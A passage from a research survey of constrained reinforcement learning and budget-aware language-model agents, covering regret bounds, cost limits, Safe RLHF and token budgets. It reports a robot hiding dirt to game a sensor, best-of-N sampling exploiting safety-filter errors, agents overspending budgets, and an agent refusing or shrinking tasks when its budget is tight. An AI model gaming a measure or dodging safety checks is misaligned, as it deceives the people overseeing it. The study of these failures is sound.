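In simulations with eight states and 32,000 steps, regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than with the earlier multiplier method. Another method had negative regret, but only because its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps. The simulations used a smaller exploration bonus than the theorem requires, so they show that the idea works but don't test the exact algorithm in the proof. The method's running time is polynomial but grows as $T^{5/2}$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the computation by more than five. The agent also has to know the margin and how much future reward and cost can vary between states.

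The violation here is a signed sum, so an agent can offset a long period of heavy spending by underspending before or after it. This suits a limit on average power or delay, but the theorem does not rule out a dangerous period in the middle of the run.

### One budget for the whole of learning

In the settings discussed so far, an agent that exceeds the limit can keep learning. If it instead has a single budget for the whole learning period, every experiment uses resources that it could have spent later applying what it has learned, and learning stops when the budget runs out.

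The simplest version is the *bandits with knapsacks* problem, named after the paper *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013). In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards, and there is no state. In the knapsack version, each choice also uses up resources, one of which is time. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) sets out the linear programme that gives the benchmark. The programme finds the best fixed probabilities of choosing each option, subject to using at most $B/T$ of each resource per round on average, where $B$ is the budget for each resource and $T$ is the number of rounds.

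Suppose the agent has 2,000 units and 1,000 rounds, and chooses between a basic and a thorough attempt each round. It can spend an average of 2 units per round, so it does best by choosing each type with equal probability, which gives 600 expected successes. If the number of rounds were unlimited, it should make only basic attempts, which yield 0.4 successes per unit compared with 0.27 for thorough ones, for an expected total of 800. *Logarithmic regret bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) uses this reward per unit as its benchmark for a single resource.

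If we add a third option that uses 3 units and succeeds only 10% of the time, and the agent tries it 20 times before giving up on it, the agent has 1,940 units and 980 rounds left. It can expect 584 more successes from these. With the two it probably gained from the 20 tries, the total is 586, which is 14 fewer than if it had never tried the third option.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* proves that no algorithm can avoid such losses on every problem. With $m$ options and a budget $B$ larger than $m$, any algorithm will, on some problems, lose at least a share of the achievable reward proportional to $\sqrt{m/B}$. A budget 100 times larger reduces this share to a tenth. The hardest problems have options that are almost equally good. If the differences between options stay fixed as the budget grows, regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the budget.

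All of this assumes that rewards and costs follow fixed probabilities. If they can change arbitrarily, the agent may spend its budget too early or too late, and more past data will not help. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) illustrates this with a budget that covers half the rounds. Each unit spent earns 1 in the first half of the rounds, and either 2 or nothing in the second. An agent that saves its whole budget for the second half may earn nothing, while one that spends it all in the first may earn only half of what was possible. Spending two-thirds of the budget in the first half guarantees two-thirds of the best result in either case, and no other split guarantees more. The guarantee gets worse with more such stages. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) proves that the ratio between the benchmark and what any algorithm earns can grow with the logarithm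 of $T$.

*Online Resource Allocation in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Lee, Overman and Lee, 2023) extends the fixed-odds version to tasks with many steps. The agent has a total budget of $\rho KH$ for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The algorithm adjusts a penalty on resource use after each episode and stops before it would overspend. In one setting, the agent learns an episode's rewards and resource use only by acting, and is compared with the best single policy that uses at most $\rho H$ per episode on average. In the other, it sees them before each episode, as a hotel sees a booking request before accepting it, and is compared with a planner that knows them for every episode in advance.

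In both settings, regret grows at most as $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}/\rho$, and the total never exceeds the budget. Lee and colleagues do not need the Slater condition because the agent can always stop, which uses nothing, so its average allowance already provides a margin. This is probably why their bound has $1/\rho$ where DOPE's has $1/\xi$.

An agent can also plan for a slightly smaller budget and keep the difference as a reserve against mistakes. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) shows that this avoids overspending with high probability, provided the budget is larger than the total error the agent makes while learning. The loss of reward is proportional to the ratio of that error to the budget, so the guarantee is of little use when the budget is only slightly larger than the error.

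The agent can also recalculate its plan as its resources run down. In *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Jiang and Ye (2024) give an algorithm that repeatedly solves the planning problem with updated estimates and the agent's remaining resources. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, but the constant depends on the gap between the best corner of the linear programme and the next best. The main result assumes a simulator that the agent can query about any state and action, although Jiang and Ye extend it to agents that learn only from the states they visit.

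Experiments do less long-term harm when the limit resets every episode. With an expected-cost limit of 2 per episode, the agent's 20 tries of the useless option would lose 10 successes and exceed the limit by 1 unit each time, but they would not reduce the budget for later episodes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) studies a strict version, in which an episode ends as soon as its cost exceeds the budget and the next one begins with a full budget. A high-cost mistake then ends only the current episode, whereas under a budget shared across episodes it can also shorten the time the agent has left to learn.

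## Does staying within a cost budget make an agent safe?

The guarantees described so far apply to whatever number the designer calls cost. An agent that keeps this number low is safe in the ordinary sense, meaning that it does little harm, only if the number reflects harm. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A number can express how much harm each step does.
2. The agent and its designer measure that number correctly.
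3. The harm of a run is the sum of the harms of its steps.
4. The limit still holds where the agent works after training.

If all four premises are true and the budget is small enough, total harm stays small, either on average or in every run, depending on the type of limit. But any one of the premises can fail while the others hold.

### Turning harm into a number

In Safety-Gymnasium, costs include touching or moving a hazard (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). These are easy to count because the simulator tracks the position of every object. Real harms are often harder to define. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) adds cases that depend on human judgement,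 such as uncomfortable manoeuvres by a self-driving car.

A designer can ask a language model to write the cost function. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives the model a description of the safety rules and of what the robot observes, and asks for a program that returns 0 for safe observations and 1 for unsafe ones. The program is meant to be slightly conservative, so it may also return 1 for near-violations. This adds a margin around the harms in the description, but any harm the description omits still has a cost of 0.

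### When the measured cost is wrong

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example of a measurement failure. An agent with a budget of zero chooses between a safe action, with no reward and no cost, and an unsafe one, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. It trains on a learned model of its environment. The model's data contain no example of the harm, so it predicts a cost of zero for both actions. The designer measures the real cost after each round and raises the multiplier. But the penalty is the multiplier times the *predicted* cost, which is always zero, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action while the multiplier grows without bound. Smaller errors matter too. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated future cost as a key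 cause of violations during training.

An agent can also score well on a measurement without achieving what it is meant to measure. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation in which a robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor rewards the robot for every cell that doesn't look dirty. After training on this reward alone, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for each covered patch and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four patches. In this second run, it also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement.

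In this environment, the robot's sensor reward always equals the number of patches it delivers plus the cost. For the second robot, this was $3=2+1$, because it picked up a third patch and never delivered it. If a hard cap kept the cost at $K$ or less, the robot would deliver at least its sensor reward minus $K$ in every run. (Osei proves this but uses a fixed penalty in the experiments.) The guarantee holds only if the cost covers every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also point the sensor at a wall, it could gain reward with no deliveries and no cost, even under a cap of zero. Designers rarely have a complete list of such tricks outside a toy problem.

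Optimisation can turn a small error rate in a safety check into a high chance of an unsafe result. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that sample $N$ responses from a language model, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe responses that pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. The chance of returning one is $1-0.99^N$, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

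The test used 714 adversarial prompts and a second classifier to judge which responses were really unsafe. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model and the same filter, it fell to 6.8%. The risk therefore depends on both the filter's error rate and whether the reward model gives high scores to the responses that the filter wrongly accepts. A sampling method that limits how strongly the reward affects the choice made the increase smaller with the first reward model. With the second, it returned more unsafe responses (8.7%) than taking the highest-scoring response did.

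Training under a cost limit is similar, because the learner looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose measured cost is low enough. It will tend to favour policies whose cost the designer has underestimated, although the mathematical results of Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto cover only independent samples.

### Harms that don't add up

An irreversible act may add very little to the total cost. Suppose an agent that manages files has a budget of 25 and incurs a cost of 1 for each file it wrongly deletes. Deleting 20 files that have backups adds 20 to the total, while deleting the only copy of a customer database adds 1. The designer could raise the cost of deleting the database to 1,000. A limit on every run would rule that deletion out, but an expected-cost limit of 25 would still allow it in 2.5% of runs. Banning the action or requiring a person's approval is simpler, provided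 the designer knows in advance which acts are irreversible.

Some harms arise only from a combination of actions. Publishing an account name may be harmless, and so may publishing a password without naming its account, but publishing both gives strangers access. If the designer scores each action separately, the total cost doesn't include this harm. The cost of a step can include it if the state records what the agent has already published.

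A running total of costs can also register harm too late to prevent it. A car heading for a tree too fast to stop has not hit anything yet, so its total is still zero, although an accurate estimate of its future cost, or cost-to-go, would include the collision. Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable the *backward reachable tube*.

### When conditions change

Suppose a robot enters unsafe zones on 2% of its 1,000 steps in training, for an average cost of 20 against a limit of 25. If the robot then moves to a building that is twice as crowded and this share doubles, its average cost rises to 40. That is over the limit, even though neither the policy nor the way cost is measured has changed.

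The cost measurement can also become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues trained a cost model on stored runs of a simulated navigation task, then used its estimates to train a policy. The policy's true cost was 22.7, above the limit of 20. When they kept updating the cost model with newly labelled runs from the current policy, the true cost fell to 18.5.

### Learning the cost from people

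One response to these problems is to learn the cost from people instead of writing it by hand. In *inverse constraint learning*, the learner studies an expert's demonstrations for behaviour that the expert avoided even though it would have earned more reward, and infers that some constraint forbids it. A driver who goes around a patch of ground may be avoiding a bog, or may have another reason. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so the usual approach looks for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely.

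Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this method learns the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just the failures. A competent driver avoids both crashes and the states that inevitably lead to them, so the method can't tell the two apart from demonstrations. This partly answers the problem of late costs, because an agent heading for failure violates the learned constraint before the failure happens.

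But the constraint then depends on the vehicle. In simulations with a circular obstacle, the forbidden region was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one. An agile car that uses the sluggish car's constraint will stay further from the obstacle than it needs to. A sluggish car can use the agile car's constraint safely if it plans ahead, but if it only checks its current state, it may react too late to avoid the obstacle.

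Comparisons are usually cheaper to collect than demonstrations. A person looks at two runs and says which is safer, and the learner fits a cost $\hat C$ to each run so that

$$\Pr(\text{run 1 is judged safer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C_2-\hat C_1)}} .$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It ranks runs well, but an expected-cost limit also depends on the size of the costs. Three runs that cost 1, 2 and 3 have the same ranking as three that cost 1, 2 and 300, but the averages are 2 and 101. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs often resemble the second set, because one collision can leave a robot among hazards where it collides again. They found that the Bradley–Terry model underestimates such costs, and that policies trained with it exceeded the true limit on five of six simulated robot tasks.

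Their remedy uses labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. Standard training pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe run above the limit, while theirs pushes it above the limit plus a margin, which they call a *dead zone*. The table gives reward, then true cost, for three navigation tasks.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | Standard comparison model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
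| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 8.7 / 37.5 |

The full method, which also trains the cost model to separate runs clearly, met the limit on all six tasks, though on Push it lost a third of the reward. The margin needs tuning, since too large a value makes the agent overcautious. The method also assumes that people's judgements are correct and consistent. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that such methods also require people to judge safety separately from success at the task, whereas ordinary preferences mix the two.

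### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of a learned harm cost is in language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

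They first formulated the goal as a cost of at most zero for every response. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0 ,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the model's response and $d$ a number that sets how strict the limit is. They used primal-dual training to enforce it. Since harmless responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. Nine responses that cost −1 and one that costs 8 have an average of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

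Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human judges rated 53.08% of its responses to the test prompts as harmful before training and 2.45% after. In human evaluations, its Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. A lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. None of seven fixed penalties balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. The researchers also added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions of the model, so some of the improvement probably came from better data.

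A version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified only 86% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful and ranked only 70% of pairs correctly. The method also covers only single-turn conversations, so it limits the average harm per response rather than the total harm over a conversation or an agent's run.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of average cost, then tests it on held-out prompts. It releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of 30 trials produced an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without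 a failure would occur about 4% of the time. In one trial at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

The guarantee applies to the learned cost, so a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless still counts as safe. The guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling those in training, but Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

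Other successors changed the type of model or how they enforce the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to multimodal models, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the model generates a response, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues tested their dead-zone method on a small Llama model. It beat its comparison model on harmlessness in 82.1% of cases, as judged by another language model, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. All these methods still depend on a learned or hand-designed measure of harm.

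### From a budget to a limit on each action

To stop single dangerous actions that a total budget would allow, the method in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, called CPSS, turns the budget into a threshold for each action while the agent is running. If $C_t$ is the cost so far and $T$ the number of steps, the threshold is

$$\tau_t=g_t\,\frac{B-C_t}{T-t+\epsilon},$$

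where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This is an equal share of the remaining budget for each remaining step, multiplied by a factor $g_t$ between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the agent proposes an action that costs more than $\tau_t$, CPSS replaces it with a safer one.

With a budget of 10, 100 steps and $g_t=1$, the threshold starts at about 0.1. If the agent uses none of the budget for 50 steps, the threshold rises to 0.2, and if it uses none until the last step, that step may use nearly 10. The budget part of the rule thus becomes more permissive as unused budget builds up. It never becomes stricter as long as every action respects it, because an action that uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget leaves at least as large a share for each later step. Only the traffic factor, or an action that uses more than predicted,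 can lower the threshold.

The paper proves that the total cost stays within the budget if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. They can add up to much more, about 52 for an agent that never incurs a cost. The total cost still can't exceed the budget of 10, because CPSS only permits actions whose cost fits within what remains. This assumes that CPSS has the cost of each action before the agent takes it and that at least one action always fits within the remaining budget. The second assumption fails when, for example, a car can no longer avoid a crash.

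Equal shares can also rule out good plans. With 4 units for two steps, the first threshold is 2, so the agent can't make a thorough attempt for 3 units and then a basic one for 1, although it can make them in the opposite order. Because the threshold applies only to immediate cost, it also allows an action that has no immediate cost but makes a collision unavoidable. *Safety Modulation* (2025) instead treats an action as unsafe if the cost so far plus the predicted future cost exceeds the limit. This test can detect delayed harm, but only if the prediction is accurate.

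The CPSS experiments used four simulated driving tasks (merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack), each under four levels of change in traffic. Adding CPSS to the same trained policy reduced its average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%, with reductions of 84% to 96% on individual tasks.

These results show that replacing risky actions helped, but they don't show that the budget rule was the reason, because the only comparison was with no filter. A fixed threshold might have done as well. Some results also varied widely between runs. At the intersection under the greatest change in traffic, the unfiltered collision rate was 1.44% with a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points. The reported measures were collisions, proximity risk and minimum distance, so they don't show whether CPSS made the cars slower or less likely to finish the task.

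### Capping resources and limiting harm

A cap on tokens, money or time limits how much an agent does, but harm also depends on what it does. Such a cap is easier to enforce than a limit on harm because a provider can count tokens exactly and refuse the next call. If every action uses at least 500 tokens, a budget of a million tokens allows at most 2,000 actions. This also limits total harm if the maximum harm per action is known, but that maximum may be very high for an agent that can delete a database, and the delete command may use few tokens.

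A resource cap is more useful against harms that need many steps, such as sending thousands of unwanted messages one at a time. It is less useful if the agent can start a program that keeps sending them after the agent stops, unless the cap also covers that program. Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm, for example if it has moved only half of a set of records that the system needs in one place.

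A harm limit can rule out a destructive action that uses few resources and still allow a long but harmless run. Its guarantee is only as good as its measure of harm, and an agent can stay within the limit while spending a lot of money. A designer who cares about both money and harm therefore needs a separate limit for each.

Some actions need stricter rules than a limit on either kind of total. Bloor and colleagues describe a control problem for chemical plants with two such rules. One restricts which settings the controller may choose in each state, and the other requires conditions such as temperature to stay within safe bounds with high probability at every step. The equivalent for a software agent would be to withhold permission for irreversible deletions and check the system's state after each action, while a token budget limits the length of the run.

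## Can language-model agents be made to respect a stated budget?

A provider can hold any agent to a token budget by refusing its next call, but the agent may then have spent the budget without producing anything useful. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for developers on Anthropic's platform, demonstrates this with an agent that writes market reports. The platform adds up the list price of the agent's tokens and pauses the agent when the total reaches a cap. With a cap of 10 cents, the agent made 11 tool calls, nearly all of them web searches, and stopped before it had written anything. It had spent 12 cents, because the platform enforces the cap between calls and lets the current one finish. When Avilla raised the cap to \$5, the agent resumed and finished the report for \$1.83.

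An agent that took the 10 cents into account could have written a shorter report from fewer sources. Two measures distinguish this skill from merely staying within the limit. *Within-budget success* is the share of runs that solve the task without exceeding the budget. *Compliance* is the share of runs, solved or not, that end within the budget when nothing cuts them off. An agent that gives up immediately scores perfectly on compliance and zero on within-budget success. Researchers have tried to improve both measures by telling the agent how much of the budget is left, by training it, and by steering it with a separate program.

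### Telling the agent what is left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests Budget Tracker, a display that shows an agent how much of its budget remains and requires no extra training of the model. The agents answer questions by searching the web, alternating between reasoning and calling either a search engine or a browser that fetches a whole page. Each tool has its own budget of calls, and the run stops when either budget is used up. Budget Tracker starts with brief advice on how to use the tools when the budget is large or small. After every tool result, it adds a few lines listing the calls used and remaining for each tool.

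The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
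| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and 10 calls per tool, the agent was about as accurate as it was without the tracker and with 100 calls per tool, and it cost 31.3% less. But when the budget was 10 calls per tool in both cases, the tracker increased spending by 31%. Accuracy rose by 24%, so a correct answer cost about 53 cents with the tracker and 50 cents without it. The tracker seems to help mainly by getting the agent to use calls it would otherwise have left unused, particularly to read pages.

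The results with 100 calls fit this explanation. Without the tracker, the agent stopped after only about 14 searches, either because its answer seemed good enough or because it was stuck. With the tracker, its accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 9.7% to 10.7%. Some of these gains are not much larger than the variation between runs, but accuracy rose for all three models on all three sets of questions.

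The same team built a larger system, BATS, on this idea. It sorts the clues in a question into those that can suggest candidate answers and those that can only check them, because starting with a checking clue can use up calls without producing a candidate. It also keeps a branching checklist of steps and their outcomes so the agent does not repeat them. When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step compares it with each clue and checks the remaining budget. It then accepts the answer, continues along the same line or switches to another. Before continuing or switching, it replaces the record of the run with a summary to save tokens.

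A cutoff enforced the budgets in these experiments, so they do not measure compliance. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, let some agents overspend. They used 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools, and drew the price of each tool at random between 5 and 50 units per call. Without price information, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within the budget on 34.5% of tasks. When the prompt gave the prices and the spending so far, compliance rose to 67.2%. For GPT-5 nano, a model that reasons before it acts, it rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of tasks, often because it kept retrying failed calls.

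Some commercial models are also given a running count of the tokens they have left. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a 2026 documentation page, describes a test feature that does this on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models. The developer sets a token budget for the whole task. This budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. Developers who need a strict limit have to set one separately.

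The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each token only once, when Claude first reads or writes it. In the introduction's example of 50 calls, the countdown would fall by about 100,000 tokens, while Claude would read 2.95 million tokens across all the calls.

Claude may rush if the budget is too small. Anthropic warns that with 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding work, Claude may refuse the task, attempt a much smaller version or stop early with a partial result. Claude also finishes sooner than it needs to if the developer's program resends the full history and also subtracts past spending from the budget, because the countdown then falls too fast. To avoid setting the budget too low, Anthropic suggests measuring token use on typical tasks first, then starting with a budget large enough for 99% of them. A budget this large helps an unusually long run end tidily,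 but it rarely forces Claude to choose between actions, so it is a weak test of rationing.

### Does a different budget change the agent's choices?

An agent can stay within its budget without taking it into account. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving agents the same tasks under different budgets. Each action uses a set number of units: 18 for a local keyword search, 22 to read a document, 70 for a broader web search and 260 for a deep-research tool that carries out a longer investigation. In 115 of the 304 tasks, the tools that use fewer units cannot reach a necessary piece of evidence, so the agent has to use deep research. In another 72, a search that uses fewer units already finds the answer, so deep research is a waste.

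A run with deep research uses about 322 units. On tasks that need deep research, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, so only the smallest was too small for such a run. On tasks that don't need it, they gave three models budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units. The table shows how often each model chose deep research.

| Model and type of task | Tight budget | Medium budget | Loose budget |
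|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, deep research needed | 0% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4, not needed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet, not needed | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not needed | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5.4 hardly ever bought deep research, even when the task required it and the budget allowed it. Gemini bought more of it when the budget grew, but on tasks that a search using fewer units would have solved. Wu and colleagues conclude that "budget compliance is not budget conditioning". Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 spent the least of the three models, averaging 97 units per task, but it succeeded on only 3.9% of tasks. It therefore spent about 2,500 units per success, nearly three times as much as Sonnet.

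A countdown lets the agent check whether an action fits the remaining budget, but not whether it already has good enough evidence, and these tasks depend on both. The GPT-5.4 result may also have less to do with budgets than it seems. On the tasks that needed deep research, the model called no tools in 64% to 79% of runs, so its main problem may have been a tendency not to use them. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per budget, and all three models are now well behind the best available.

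Among the newer agents tested, which work in a folder of files, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 did best, solving 65.1% of tasks. However, these agents saw a different price list, and the test did not record which priced actions they took, so their results don't show how well they chose what to buy.

### Training the agent on many budgets

If a countdown in the prompt is not enough, training may teach the agent how to use it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tried this with two open models, Qwen3.5 at 4 and 9 billion parameters. They gave the agent the budget-augmented state as text. The prompt gives the total budget and some advice on saving the resource, and a message after every turn gives the amount remaining or, if the agent has overspent, the size of the excess.

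Most of the experiments used AppWorld, in which an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. The budget limited the agent's turns, its calls to the apps' functions (API calls) or the tokens it generated. The other environment was BabyAI, a grid of rooms described in text, with a budget of turns. A BabyAI agent can save turns by sending several moves at once, but it then sees nothing until all of them are done. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment and resource, using six budgets for each model. For the 9-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, the turn budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

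In each round of training, the agent attempts the same task eight times with the same budget, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers compared eleven ways of scoring attempts. One rewards success alone, and the table gives the other ten. In the table, $R$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, $x$ is spending divided by the budget, $(x-1)_+$ is the larger of $x-1$ and 0, and $\sigma$ is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The middle columns show the score of an attempt that spends 1.5 times its budget. The last column shows how far each method's within-budget success fell short of the best method's at each budget, averaged over eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

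| Name | Score | Solved at 1.5 times budget | Failed at 1.5 times budget | Average gap to best, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | $R-\Lambda-\tfrac12\min(x-1,1)$ if over, otherwise $R$ | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.9 |
| Gate | $R$ within budget, 0 over | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | $R-\min(1,x/2)$ | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R+1-2\sigma(2(x-1)_+)$ | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
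| Sigmoid | $R-\sigma(2(x-1))$ | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.3 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2(x-1)_+}$ | 0.37 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | $R$ within budget, −1 over | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | $R-\Lambda$ if over, otherwise $R$ | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | $R$, with the run cut off at the budget | cannot happen | cannot happen | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | $R-\tfrac12\min((x-1)_+,1)$ | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

In Rate and Dual, $\Lambda$ is a learned multiplier for the chance constraint that at most 5% of runs may exceed the budget. Each training budget has its own multiplier, so compliance with a generous budget cannot make up for exceeding a tight one. The multipliers are capped so that a solved task, even over budget, never scores below a failed one within budget. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

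Training made a large difference. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 turns and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 19%, even though both saw the countdown. Training on success alone helped them solve more tasks, but their compliance with the budget remained weak. Training with the better budget-based scores improved both success and compliance compared with no training and with success-only training. Every method used the same prompts, so the gain over success-only training must come from how the score treated spending.

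The agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual also made more API calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with 10 turns compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn at every budget. For most AppWorld budgets, agents used more of the resource when they had more of it and when the task was harder. Their use of API calls depended much more on the task's difficulty than on the budget.

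On AppWorld, this behaviour carried over to budgets that the agents had not seen in training, including values between the training budgets for all three resources and values outside their range for turns and API calls. The gains also persisted on 417 harder tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, and in ASTRA, a separate set of 3,116 tasks involving email, calendars and messages. ASTRA resembled AppWorld fairly closely, since the researchers gave it the same Python interface and similar instructions. They tested BabyAI agents only on the budgets used in training.

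### Why overspent runs are useful in training

Trunc and Gate both give no reward for a solution that arrives after the budget has run out, but Gate came 4.2 points closer to the best method on average. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed within the budget and the other six go over. Each of those six scores below the average of 0.25. Under Gate, training then makes every action in them less likely, including the ones after the limit. Under Trunc, the attempt is cut off at the limit, so the agent gets no practice in recognising that it should have stopped, and perfect compliance in training is evidence only that the cutoff worked.

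Most of the other scores are also higher for an over-budget success than for an over-budget failure. This helps at tight budgets, where the agent may rarely solve the task within budget but can still learn from solutions that exceed it. A penalty that grows with the excess also helps in this situation. If all eight attempts fail and go over budget, Gate gives them all zero and Rate subtracts the same amount from each, so neither can rank them. Dual would subtract 0.4 more from an attempt that is 90% over budget than from one that is 10% over, and the agent can learn from that difference.

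The penalty for overspending must be large enough, though. Suppose an agent can solve a task with probability 0.3 within the budget, or 0.8 by spending 50% more. Under Linear-Mag, staying within the budget scores 0.3 on average and overspending scores $0.8-0.25=0.55$, so training favours overspending. This may be why Linear-Mag did so badly.

Gate-Neg carries the opposite risk. Near the end of its budget, an agent might have a 40% chance of finishing in time, a 50% chance of going over and a 10% chance of failing within the budget. Stopping now scores 0. Continuing has an expected score of 0.4 under Gate, so the agent should try, but $0.4-0.5=-0.1$ under Gate-Neg, so it should give up. A flat penalty thus raises compliance by discouraging attempts that might have worked. Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, but its average gap in within-budget success was 6.0 points, against 3.3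 for Gate. Gate-Neg may be the better choice if the user has to pay for any excess, but if a cutoff will stop the agent anyway, Gate's bolder behaviour has no added downside.

These rankings are rough, partly because most results come from a single training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues trained Linear-Mag three times, its within-budget success at intermediate budgets varied by around ten points, so the differences of under a point among the top four methods mean little. Gate-Neg had a larger average gap than Gate but was the best method at more individual budgets. Trunc's shorter attempts also need less computation, which a comparison at an equal number of training updates does not account for.

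### A limit on average length

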